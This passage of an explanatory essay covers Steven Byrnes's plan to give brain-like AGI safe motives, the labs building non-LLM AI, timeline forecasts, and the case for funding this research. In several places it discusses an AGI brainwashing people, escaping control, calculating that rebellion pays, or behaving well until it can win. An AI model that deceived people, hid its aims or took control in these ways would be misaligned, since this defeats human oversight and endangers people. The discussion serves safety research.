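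The AGI might ignore humans as most humans ignore bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes is inclined to tune its detectors to people and leave out animals. The AGI would then treat animals as well as people wanted it to, so their treatment would depend on the same human attitudes that the commenter criticized.

Designers could try to remove the cruel drives. Byrnes thinks the circuits behind compassion and spite can be separated well enough to do this, and the simplest method would be to make the AGI treat everyone as a friend. But if the AGI understands other people's emotions partly by briefly simulating them, leaving out a major emotion could damage that understanding. Other good and bad drives may be impossible to separate.

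An AGI motivated only by sympathy would be dangerous too, because it might drug everyone to keep them happy. Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would prevent this by making the AGI proud of respecting people's wishes. He argues that some balance between the two should exist, because extremely strong sympathy would overwhelm everything else and extremely weak sympathy would do nothing. He admits that this isn't a proof. The range between those extremes might contain only different kinds of failure, and nobody knows how strong the sympathy should be.

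### Kindness without equals

In his 2025 review, Byrnes said his biggest worry about this plan was that human social instincts might work only in human circumstances, including a rough balance of power that would have to last as long as the AGI existed.

Byrnes explores the worry about power through an imaginary argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught. A superintelligence might never picture this, because it could think of lies that nobody would detect. If it wanted admiration, it might brainwash people into adoring it.

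The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to a cartoon character, who can't catch or reward them. Byrnes notices that he hates being dishonest even when nobody would mind, but is quite willing to annoy people by disagreeing with them. He takes this as a sign that he cares about being honest and correct, not just about getting caught. The optimist also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore for about thirty years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble.

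The example of one politician is weak evidence, especially since Byrnes concedes that Lee didn't have absolute power. Byrnes concludes that good motives can survive a great imbalance of power, but that this won't happen automatically. Intelligence doesn't guarantee good motives either, and Byrnes contrasts the mathematician Emmy Noether, whom he considers both brilliant and a good person, with the physicist William Shockley, whom he considers only brilliant.

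Designers couldn't argue that an AGI was safe because it resembled humans. It would have a different upbringing, perhaps ten times as many neurons, and an incomplete copy of human drives. Byrnes thinks designers can realistically hope to understand the 20% of the circuitry that explains 80% of human social behavior. They would then need a detailed theory, which nobody has written, of how drives and experience combine to produce moral intuitions.

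Experience could still help make an AGI's motives safe. In 2017 Jilk and colleagues proposed reverse-engineering human social instincts, installing them in an AGI and then raising it in a loving family. Byrnes agrees that the instincts must come first, since people who raised chimpanzees with affection have sometimes been badly injured by them. He thinks the upbringing would probably work but might take too long. An AGI that ran 1,000 times as fast as a brain could get 20 years of experience in about a week, but if it also needed 5,000 hours of live conversation with people, that alone would take about 30 weeks.

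Several copies of the AGI could talk to different people at once and combine what they learned. Byrnes also suggests showing the AGI sped-up videos, with labels marking the people it should admire. Programmers might be able to choose an AGI's heroes, which parents can't do for their teenagers. He says this is speculation.

### An AGI that takes pride in honesty

By 2026 Byrnes had a favorite version of the plan, although he wrote, "I hate it and expect it to fail." He wanted an AGI that enjoys working out what is true and takes pride in telling people. It would study how to protect the world from a dangerous superintelligence and discuss the options with humans, who would decide what to do.

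Byrnes thinks people can come to take pride in something in two ways. Someone might become a proud wine expert because their friends admire wine experts. Or they might love wine first, come to admire other people who love it, and then feel proud of resembling those people. Byrnes prefers the second route for an AGI, because an AGI that simply wanted approval would find it easier to seem honest than to be honest. Programmers would reward the AGI for resolving its own confusion and give it Approval Reward. He hopes the two would combine into pride in honesty and clear thinking, as he believes they did in him.

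This is a weak basis for a plan, because Byrnes can't yet explain exactly how the two drives would combine, and most of his evidence comes from examining his own mind. He acknowledges that he may like the idea because it feels familiar. The plan could also fail even if the AGI were honest, because people might reject unwelcome advice. An AGI that cared a lot about the future might then decide to escape and solve the problem itself.

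He considers an obedient assistant harder to make safe. If it wanted immediate approval, it would flatter its users, and if it wanted their eventual approval, it might brainwash them. His preferred AGI would have to keep disagreeing with people when it thought they were making an important mistake.

A commenter suggested making AIs averse to risk instead, an idea William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley have developed. Such an AI would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world. Byrnes replied with an example in which a rebellion has a 50% chance of giving the AI everything it wants. If the rebellion fails, a rival superintelligence destroys the AI and it gets nothing. If the AI gives honest advice instead, it receives a small payment if people follow the advice in time, and otherwise ends up the same way as in a failed rebellion. However much the AI dislikes risk,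 rebellion is better for it unless honest advice has more than a 50% chance of working. The commenter thought honest work would almost certainly reduce the danger. They disagreed mainly about how hard it would be to defend the world against a rival superintelligence, and changing the AI's attitude to risk wouldn't settle that.

### Other neuroscience, and what researchers could test

Other researchers want to use neuroscience for AI safety in ways that don't depend on Byrnes's theory. In 2024 Patrick Mineault and colleagues, including Marblestone and Zador, published a roadmap called *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. Their proposals include training AI on recordings of brain activity, learning from the brain how to make perception more reliable, and using neuroscientists' methods to study artificial networks. They also discuss working out what the brain's learning systems optimize, which is close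 to Byrnes's project. Researchers can try several of these ideas on existing AI, whereas Byrnes's plan is for a kind of AI that nobody has built.

Byrnes supports his plan with neuroscience, thought experiments and everyday behavior, but no results from artificial agents. He says it is still far from a complete proposal, which would list every assumption and explain how to test each one. Some of these tests might not require brain-like AGI. For example, researchers could give a simple RL agent a predictor that learned only when another agent was visible, then check whether the first agent still avoided harming the other when it was out of sight. If it did, that would support the mechanism, but it wouldn't show that the agent's motives would survive superintelligence.

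Byrnes next plans to study why people's personalities differ. He thinks they differ largely because the same innate drives are stronger in some people than in others. If he could trace how those differences lead one adult to seek the truth and another to say whatever pleases people, designers would have a better idea of which drive strengths to copy in an AI.

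## Who is building it, how soon it could come, and the case for preparing now

By the end of 2026, investors had put more than $2 billion into two new companies that want to build human-level AI by a route other than LLMs. Several smaller groups are studying the brain for the same purpose. Whether any of these projects could produce a brain-like AGI depends on its methods, not on how its founders describe it.

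### LeCun's predictive models

Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after about twelve years as its chief AI scientist, to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) in Paris. According to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), the company raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old, at a valuation of $3.5 billion. AMI had no plans to earn revenue, according to Transformer's survey of alternatives to LLMs, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

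LeCun wants AI to learn how the world works by predicting what will happen next. His systems predict a compressed summary rather than every pixel. The summary leaves out unimportant detail, much as a person can expect a tree to stay standing in the wind without knowing where each leaf will be.

In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) built a small system of this kind with LeCun. An encoder network turns each video frame into a short list of numbers. A predictor network uses that list and an action to predict the list for the next frame. Training reduces the prediction error.

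This rule alone has a useless solution. If the encoder gave every frame the same list, every prediction would be perfect and the model would have learned nothing. The researchers therefore added a penalty that pushes the lists to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution:

training loss = prediction error + 0.1 × penalty for lists that don't spread out properly

A user directs the system by giving it a picture of the goal. The system tries random series of actions inside its model, keeps those it predicts will end closest to the picture, and refines them. After carrying out the first few actions, it looks again and replans.

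The model has 15 million weights and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor. It planned up to 48 times as fast as another model built on a large pretrained vision network, and did about as well on simple simulated tasks such as pushing a block into position.

This resembles the part of Byrnes's design that learns to predict sensory input, but much of the rest is missing. The model has no reward function, since the user chooses each goal, and its weights don't change while it plans. LeCun's longer-term design, described in a 2022 position paper, is closer to Byrnes's. It includes a fixed "intrinsic cost", which plays the role of drives such as pain and hunger, and a critic that learns to predict that cost. Byrnes has argued that LeCun's plan for making such a system docile would not work.

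The results so far are promising but narrow. Transformer describes a robot, controlled by a model from LeCun's time at Meta, that followed commands to move objects it had never seen. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, reports on an October study in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero concluded that a small model with good training data formed a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. But Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes research from LeCun's own circle that found current models of this kind are still brittle.

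### Learning from experience alone

David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying to build AI through reinforcement learning. Fortune (2026) reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest first funding round ever, at a valuation of $5 billion. It has no product yet. Two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describe the goal in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as a "superlearner" that discovers everything from basic movements to scientific breakthroughs through its own experience, without pre-training or imitation.

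A system like that would fit Byrnes's definition much better than an LLM does, because it would have to learn all of its purposeful behavior from rewards and would never stop learning. It would also come close to the experiment that Byrnes expects to produce a ruthless AI. He said he would be confused if it didn't.

The best published evidence for this approach comes from Silver's years at DeepMind. AlphaZero learned chess and Go without human examples, and an automated search that Silver helped develop found a better learning rule for Atari games. But games have clear scores, and a program can play millions of them quickly. Ineffable would need an environment rich enough to teach language and science, and something in that environment to reward.

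Another obstacle is that ordinary neural networks gradually lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton (who wrote "The Era of Experience" with Silver) and colleagues showed this in 2024 by training a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart. With some settings, its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a much simpler network with only one layer. The researchers largely solved the problem by continually resetting a few of the network's least useful units to random values. A brain-like AGI would need a method like this because it would have to keep learning for years.

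### Copying the cortex more directly

Jeff Hawkins's Thousand Brains Project, which began at his company Numenta, follows the brain's anatomy more closely. Hawkins thinks each small column of the cortex learns complete models of objects by tracking where its input comes from as the body moves, and that the columns then vote on what they are sensing. The project's open-source program, Monty, is named after Vernon Mountcastle, who proposed that the whole cortex runs one procedure. In tests published in 2025, Monty learned to recognize household objects and their orientation. It learned quickly and could add new objects without forgetting old ones. The Gates Foundation has provided some of the funding, but the project is tiny compared with AMI or Ineffable.

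Monty may be the most brain-like of these systems in how it learns, but it has nothing like the innate drives in Byrnes's design. Hawkins considers this an advantage. He has written that an intelligent model of the world is like a map, with no goals unless designers deliberately add them. Byrnes replies that people will add goals because they want AGI to invent sciences and build factories, which he thinks a system can do only if it wants to.

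Astera, where Byrnes works, has also funded a group called Obelisk, which drew on neuroscience to try to build more general AI. Many academics have similar aims. In 2023 Zador, LeCun, Hawkins, Marblestone and more than twenty others called for more research in "NeuroAI". As a goal for the field, they proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal would have to handle its surroundings as skillfully as a real one. Their paper doesn't describe a working system.

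Together, these groups are working on most of the parts in Byrnes's design. None has published a system that combines those parts and can match a person outside a narrow set of tasks.

### When it could arrive

In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes wrote in January 2026 that he expected superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, or between 2031 and 2051. He added that it might come sooner or later than that.

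A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* saw no good reason to expect a new approach even within ten years. The commenter argued that neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's main algorithm, and that even if LLMs stopped short of AGI, that wouldn't mean researchers were one simple insight away from it.

Another commenter replied that computing has only recently become cheap enough for the necessary experiments. In 2025, this commenter estimated that 3 × 10^23 FLOP, perhaps as much as a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000, and expected the price to fall to $30,000 within five years. At the 2025 price, the estimates from earlier sections would cost:

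| Estimate of the computation needed to train an AGI | FLOP | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Byrnes's guess | 2 × 10^22 | $13,000 |
| Cotra's lifetime figure before adjustment | 10^24 | $670,000 |
| Cotra's lifetime figure after adjustment | 10^28 | $6.7 billion |

Many groups could already afford the two lower figures, but only the largest companies could afford the highest. Even with enough money for the experiment, a group would still need to know which algorithm to run. The commenter thought cheap computing and greater investment should not, by themselves, raise anyone's estimate above about 25% for the next ten years.

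Scott Alexander takes a different approach in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from May 2026. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If we have no idea how far through its life an approach is, the chance that something replaces it within the next x years is:

x ÷ (x + its present age)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which made it sixteen. The formula gives these dates for the next advance of each size:

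| Chance that it has arrived | As important as the transformer | As important as deep learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 2029 | 2031 |
| 50% | 2035 | 2042 |
| 75% | 2053 | 2074 |

Alexander uses the 25% row to argue that needing a new approach is no reason to relax, since people who expect LLMs to reach AGI often give similar dates. He thinks AGI will probably come earlier than those dates because the number of AI researchers is growing fast. He also expects a short delay between the invention and its full use. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into building larger systems, and companies now have enormous data centers ready.

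The result depends heavily on which past advance we choose from Alexander's list of landmarks. The 50% date is 2085 if AGI needs an advance like the multi-layer networks of 1967, but 2028 if it needs one like the step-by-step reasoning of 2024. Alexander also assumes that a single advance will be enough. The next major approach might not be brain-like, so these dates are too early for brain-like AGI in particular unless he is right that progress will be faster than the rule implies.

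Commercial incentives could cause delay too. Alexander expects the leading companies to avoid risky new approaches as long as larger LLMs keep getting better. The AI researcher François Chollet has argued that excitement about LLMs set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years by drawing attention away from other research. One of Byrnes's commenters concluded that government limits on the size of training runs might therefore push companies to look for algorithms that need less computing power.

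Two forecasts from November 2026 are about AI in general. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and recent results in mathematics were a major reason for the change. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a 20% chance that rapidly accelerating progress would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for the automation of all work.

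If Patel is right, some other kind of AI will probably reach superintelligence before Byrnes's window begins in 2031. Erdil's median is near the middle of that window, which would leave more time for a new approach to appear.

### Whether language models will find the algorithm

LLMs might also bring brain-like AGI sooner by helping to invent it. One commenter told Byrnes that a much larger LLM might be clumsy but still just good enough to develop a better kind of AI within a year or two. The commenter could not think of any argument that would settle this before someone tried it.

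There is now some evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with the research.

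OpenAI reported its agents' success rates on research tasks in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finished about 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that delivers models to users.

Neither company was measuring the search for a new kind of learning algorithm, which is a much less well-specified task. If a brain-like system does nothing impressive until it is almost complete, as Byrnes expects, an agent working on a half-finished version would have no rising score to show that it was on the right track. Human researchers would have the same difficulty, but some already have a theory of the cortex they are willing to pursue for decades without much success.

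But the experiments might be very cheap. If Byrnes's guess about training is right, a company could run a thousand full attempts for about $13 million at 2025 prices. Even agents that only write the code, watch the runs and find the bugs would let a few people with good ideas test many more ideas. This seems the most likely way for LLMs to speed up the discovery in the next few years. If they doubled the pace of all the necessary work from now on, Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years would shrink to 2.5 to 12.5 years.

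### Dileep George and the case for adapting later

People who could build brain-like AGI don't all agree that anyone needs to prepare for it. Dileep George founded Numenta with Hawkins in 2005, later started the AI company Vicarious, and joined DeepMind in 2022. In 2024, Byrnes wrote a long response to a podcast interview in which George discussed the future of AGI.

Byrnes and George agree about much of the science. Both doubt that LLMs are the right kind of algorithm, and George compares them to airships and his own work to the Wright brothers' early experiments. He aims to find the cortex's learning algorithm, which both think may be the key to AGI. Byrnes wants people to solve the problem of safe motives first, and wishes George would use his talents for that.

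George said that AGI would develop gradually, so people would notice problems and adapt. He also hoped that AI would remain a tool and not become humanity's successor. Byrnes agrees that progress won't be infinitely fast, but points out that it could still be too fast for people to adapt.

Byrnes also thinks George's career shows why the gradual part of AGI's development may go unnoticed. George believes he is laying the foundations of AGI, yet few AI researchers follow his work, and politicians and the public follow it even less. Byrnes thinks superintelligence would be at most two years away by the time the new algorithms worked well enough for everyone to notice.

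A dangerous AGI also wouldn't necessarily cause small problems first. People planning a coup usually behave well until they expect to win, rather than starting with a feeble attempt and then trying a slightly stronger one. Byrnes thinks a capable AGI with bad motives would do the same, so the danger could grow steadily while everything seemed fine.

On whether AGI would remain a tool, Byrnes asks who would stop an owner from giving AGIs more independence. Even if most people preferred to run their own business and ask an AGI for advice, one person could tell a large number of AGIs to start 100,000 businesses at once and use the profits to buy chips for more AGIs. Laws could require a human to sign the paperwork, but it would be hard to make sure the human was really in charge.

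George's approach has worked for most technologies, and it would probably work for early AGIs that can't foresee a correction. Its weakness is timing. Suppose brain-like AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 5 and 25 years from now, and researchers need some number of years to learn how to give it safe motives. The chance that they finish first is:

| Years of research needed | If they start now | If they start in 5 years |
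| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100% | 75% |
| 15 | 50% | 25% |
| 25 | 0% | 0% |

Nobody knows which row applies. Starting early matters most in the middle row, where a five-year delay halves the chance of success. If the problem is easy, a late start often works, and if it is extremely hard, only a slower arrival of AGI would help.

### What preparation is worth

The case for preparing depends on how likely this route is, how much people would lose by being unprepared, how long the research takes and how many people are already doing it. Byrnes is confident in his scenario, but he has said that many alignment researchers who don't expect it still give it more than a 10% chance, which he considers enough to make it worth their attention. He scorns people who would prepare for a catastrophe only if they were more than 99.9% sure it was coming.

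*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* sets the bar even lower. It argues that a 1% chance, within a decade, of technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent research. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose there is a 1% chance that brain-like AGI arrives before any other superintelligence, and that fifty researchers working for ten years would reduce the chance that it kills everyone by a tenth of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, the expected benefit is:

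0.01 × 0.001 × 8 billion = 80,000 lives

If each researcher costs $300,000 a year, the total is $150 million, or about $1,900 per life, which would be an excellent use of money. But when the possible loss is this large, almost any research with a tiny chance of helping will pass this test, including research on other dangers, so it doesn't help a safety researcher choose between studying brain-like AGI and studying LLMs.

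That choice depends partly on how many people are already working on each problem. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 safety researchers are preparing for LLMs and 50 for brain-like AGI, which roughly matches Byrnes's estimate of how opinion in the field divides. Suppose also that either kind of AI would do equal harm if nobody were ready, and that doubling the number of people working on a problem halves the value of adding one more.

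Let p be the chance that brain-like AGI comes first, and let q be how useful a year of work on it is now, compared with a year of work on LLMs. The value of moving one person to brain-like AGI, relative to leaving them on LLMs, is:

(p × q ÷ 50) ÷ ((1 − p) ÷ 950)

A result above 1 means the person should move:

| Chance that brain-like AGI comes first | Work is equally useful (q = 1) | Half as useful (q = 0.5) | A tenth as useful (q = 0.1) |
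| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 25% | 6.3 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 19 | 9.5 | 1.9 |

The decision changes at a probability of 5% if the work is equally useful, about 10% if it is half as useful, and about 35% if it is a tenth as useful. Someone who thinks brain-like AGI would do twice as much harm can double every number in the table.

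These figures don't support moving most safety researchers to brain-like AGI. At a 10% chance and half the usefulness, the best number of people is about 53, almost the same as the number assumed at the start. At a 25% chance, it is about 143. So someone who considers Byrnes's scenario unlikely but quite possible can reasonably want this small field to grow, while still wanting most safety researchers to work on LLMs.

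### Reasons to work on something else

The strength of this case depends on p and q, and critics have reasons to lower both.

The chance that brain-like AGI comes first has probably fallen during 2026, because LLMs have improved so quickly. According to Transformer, LLMs are increasingly likely to reach some threshold of general intelligence before another approach can overtake them. But people who lead the work on LLMs are not sure. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new designs, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a roughly 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. Those ideas might be additions to LLMs, so his figure is closer to an upper limit on p than an estimate of it.

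Work done now might also be useless for the system that someone eventually builds. One commenter pointed out that brain-like AGI is only one of many possible successors to LLMs. This objection applies especially to Byrnes's theory of social drives, because it relies on details of the brain that he may have wrong and that engineers may leave out.

Research on reward functions is safer in this respect. Byrnes says it would apply to almost any AGI that learns by reinforcement. In January 2026 he added it to his list of recommended research programs, rating it four stars out of five, or five if it focuses on ideas that matter for alignment. If Ineffable succeeds, its engineers will need a reward function whether or not their system resembles a brain in other ways.

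A more recent objection is that AI will soon do this research better than people can. If agents could do a year's work in a week by 2030, a human year spent on it in 2026 would add very little. This is a good reason to put off work that agents will soon be able to do and that other people can easily check, but a weaker reason to put off experiments that take a long time however clever the researchers are. Byrnes says some approaches to alignment might require a map of the connections in a human brain, which he thought in 2024 was probably decades away. Somebody also has to judge the agents' proposals, and someone who has spent years on the problem should be better at spotting a convincing mistake.

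Finally, safety research could help people build the AI it is meant to prepare for. Anyone who explains convincingly that the cortex runs one fairly simple algorithm, and that a gaming PC might be able to run it, also shows builders what to look for. Marblestone promotes the study of how the brain teaches itself, yet he told Transformer that AI based on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous", and that we may have "dodged a bullet" by commercializing systems trained on human writing.

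Byrnes tries to limit this risk by studying the hypothalamus and brainstem rather than the cortex's learning algorithm. He believes further details of the cortex would hardly help with alignment anyway. The same worry is partly why he hasn't published his whole case against LLMs, since a good explanation of what they lack might show someone how to do better.

The two subjects are hard to separate. A theory of how innate drives train the cortex has to describe some of what the cortex does, and a better reward function could make an AGI more capable as well as kinder. In the timing example above, publishing research that made brain-like AGI arrive a year sooner would cancel out a year's head start. Researchers who expect to add less than a year's head start could still study reward functions, but they should think carefully before publishing anything about how the cortex learns.
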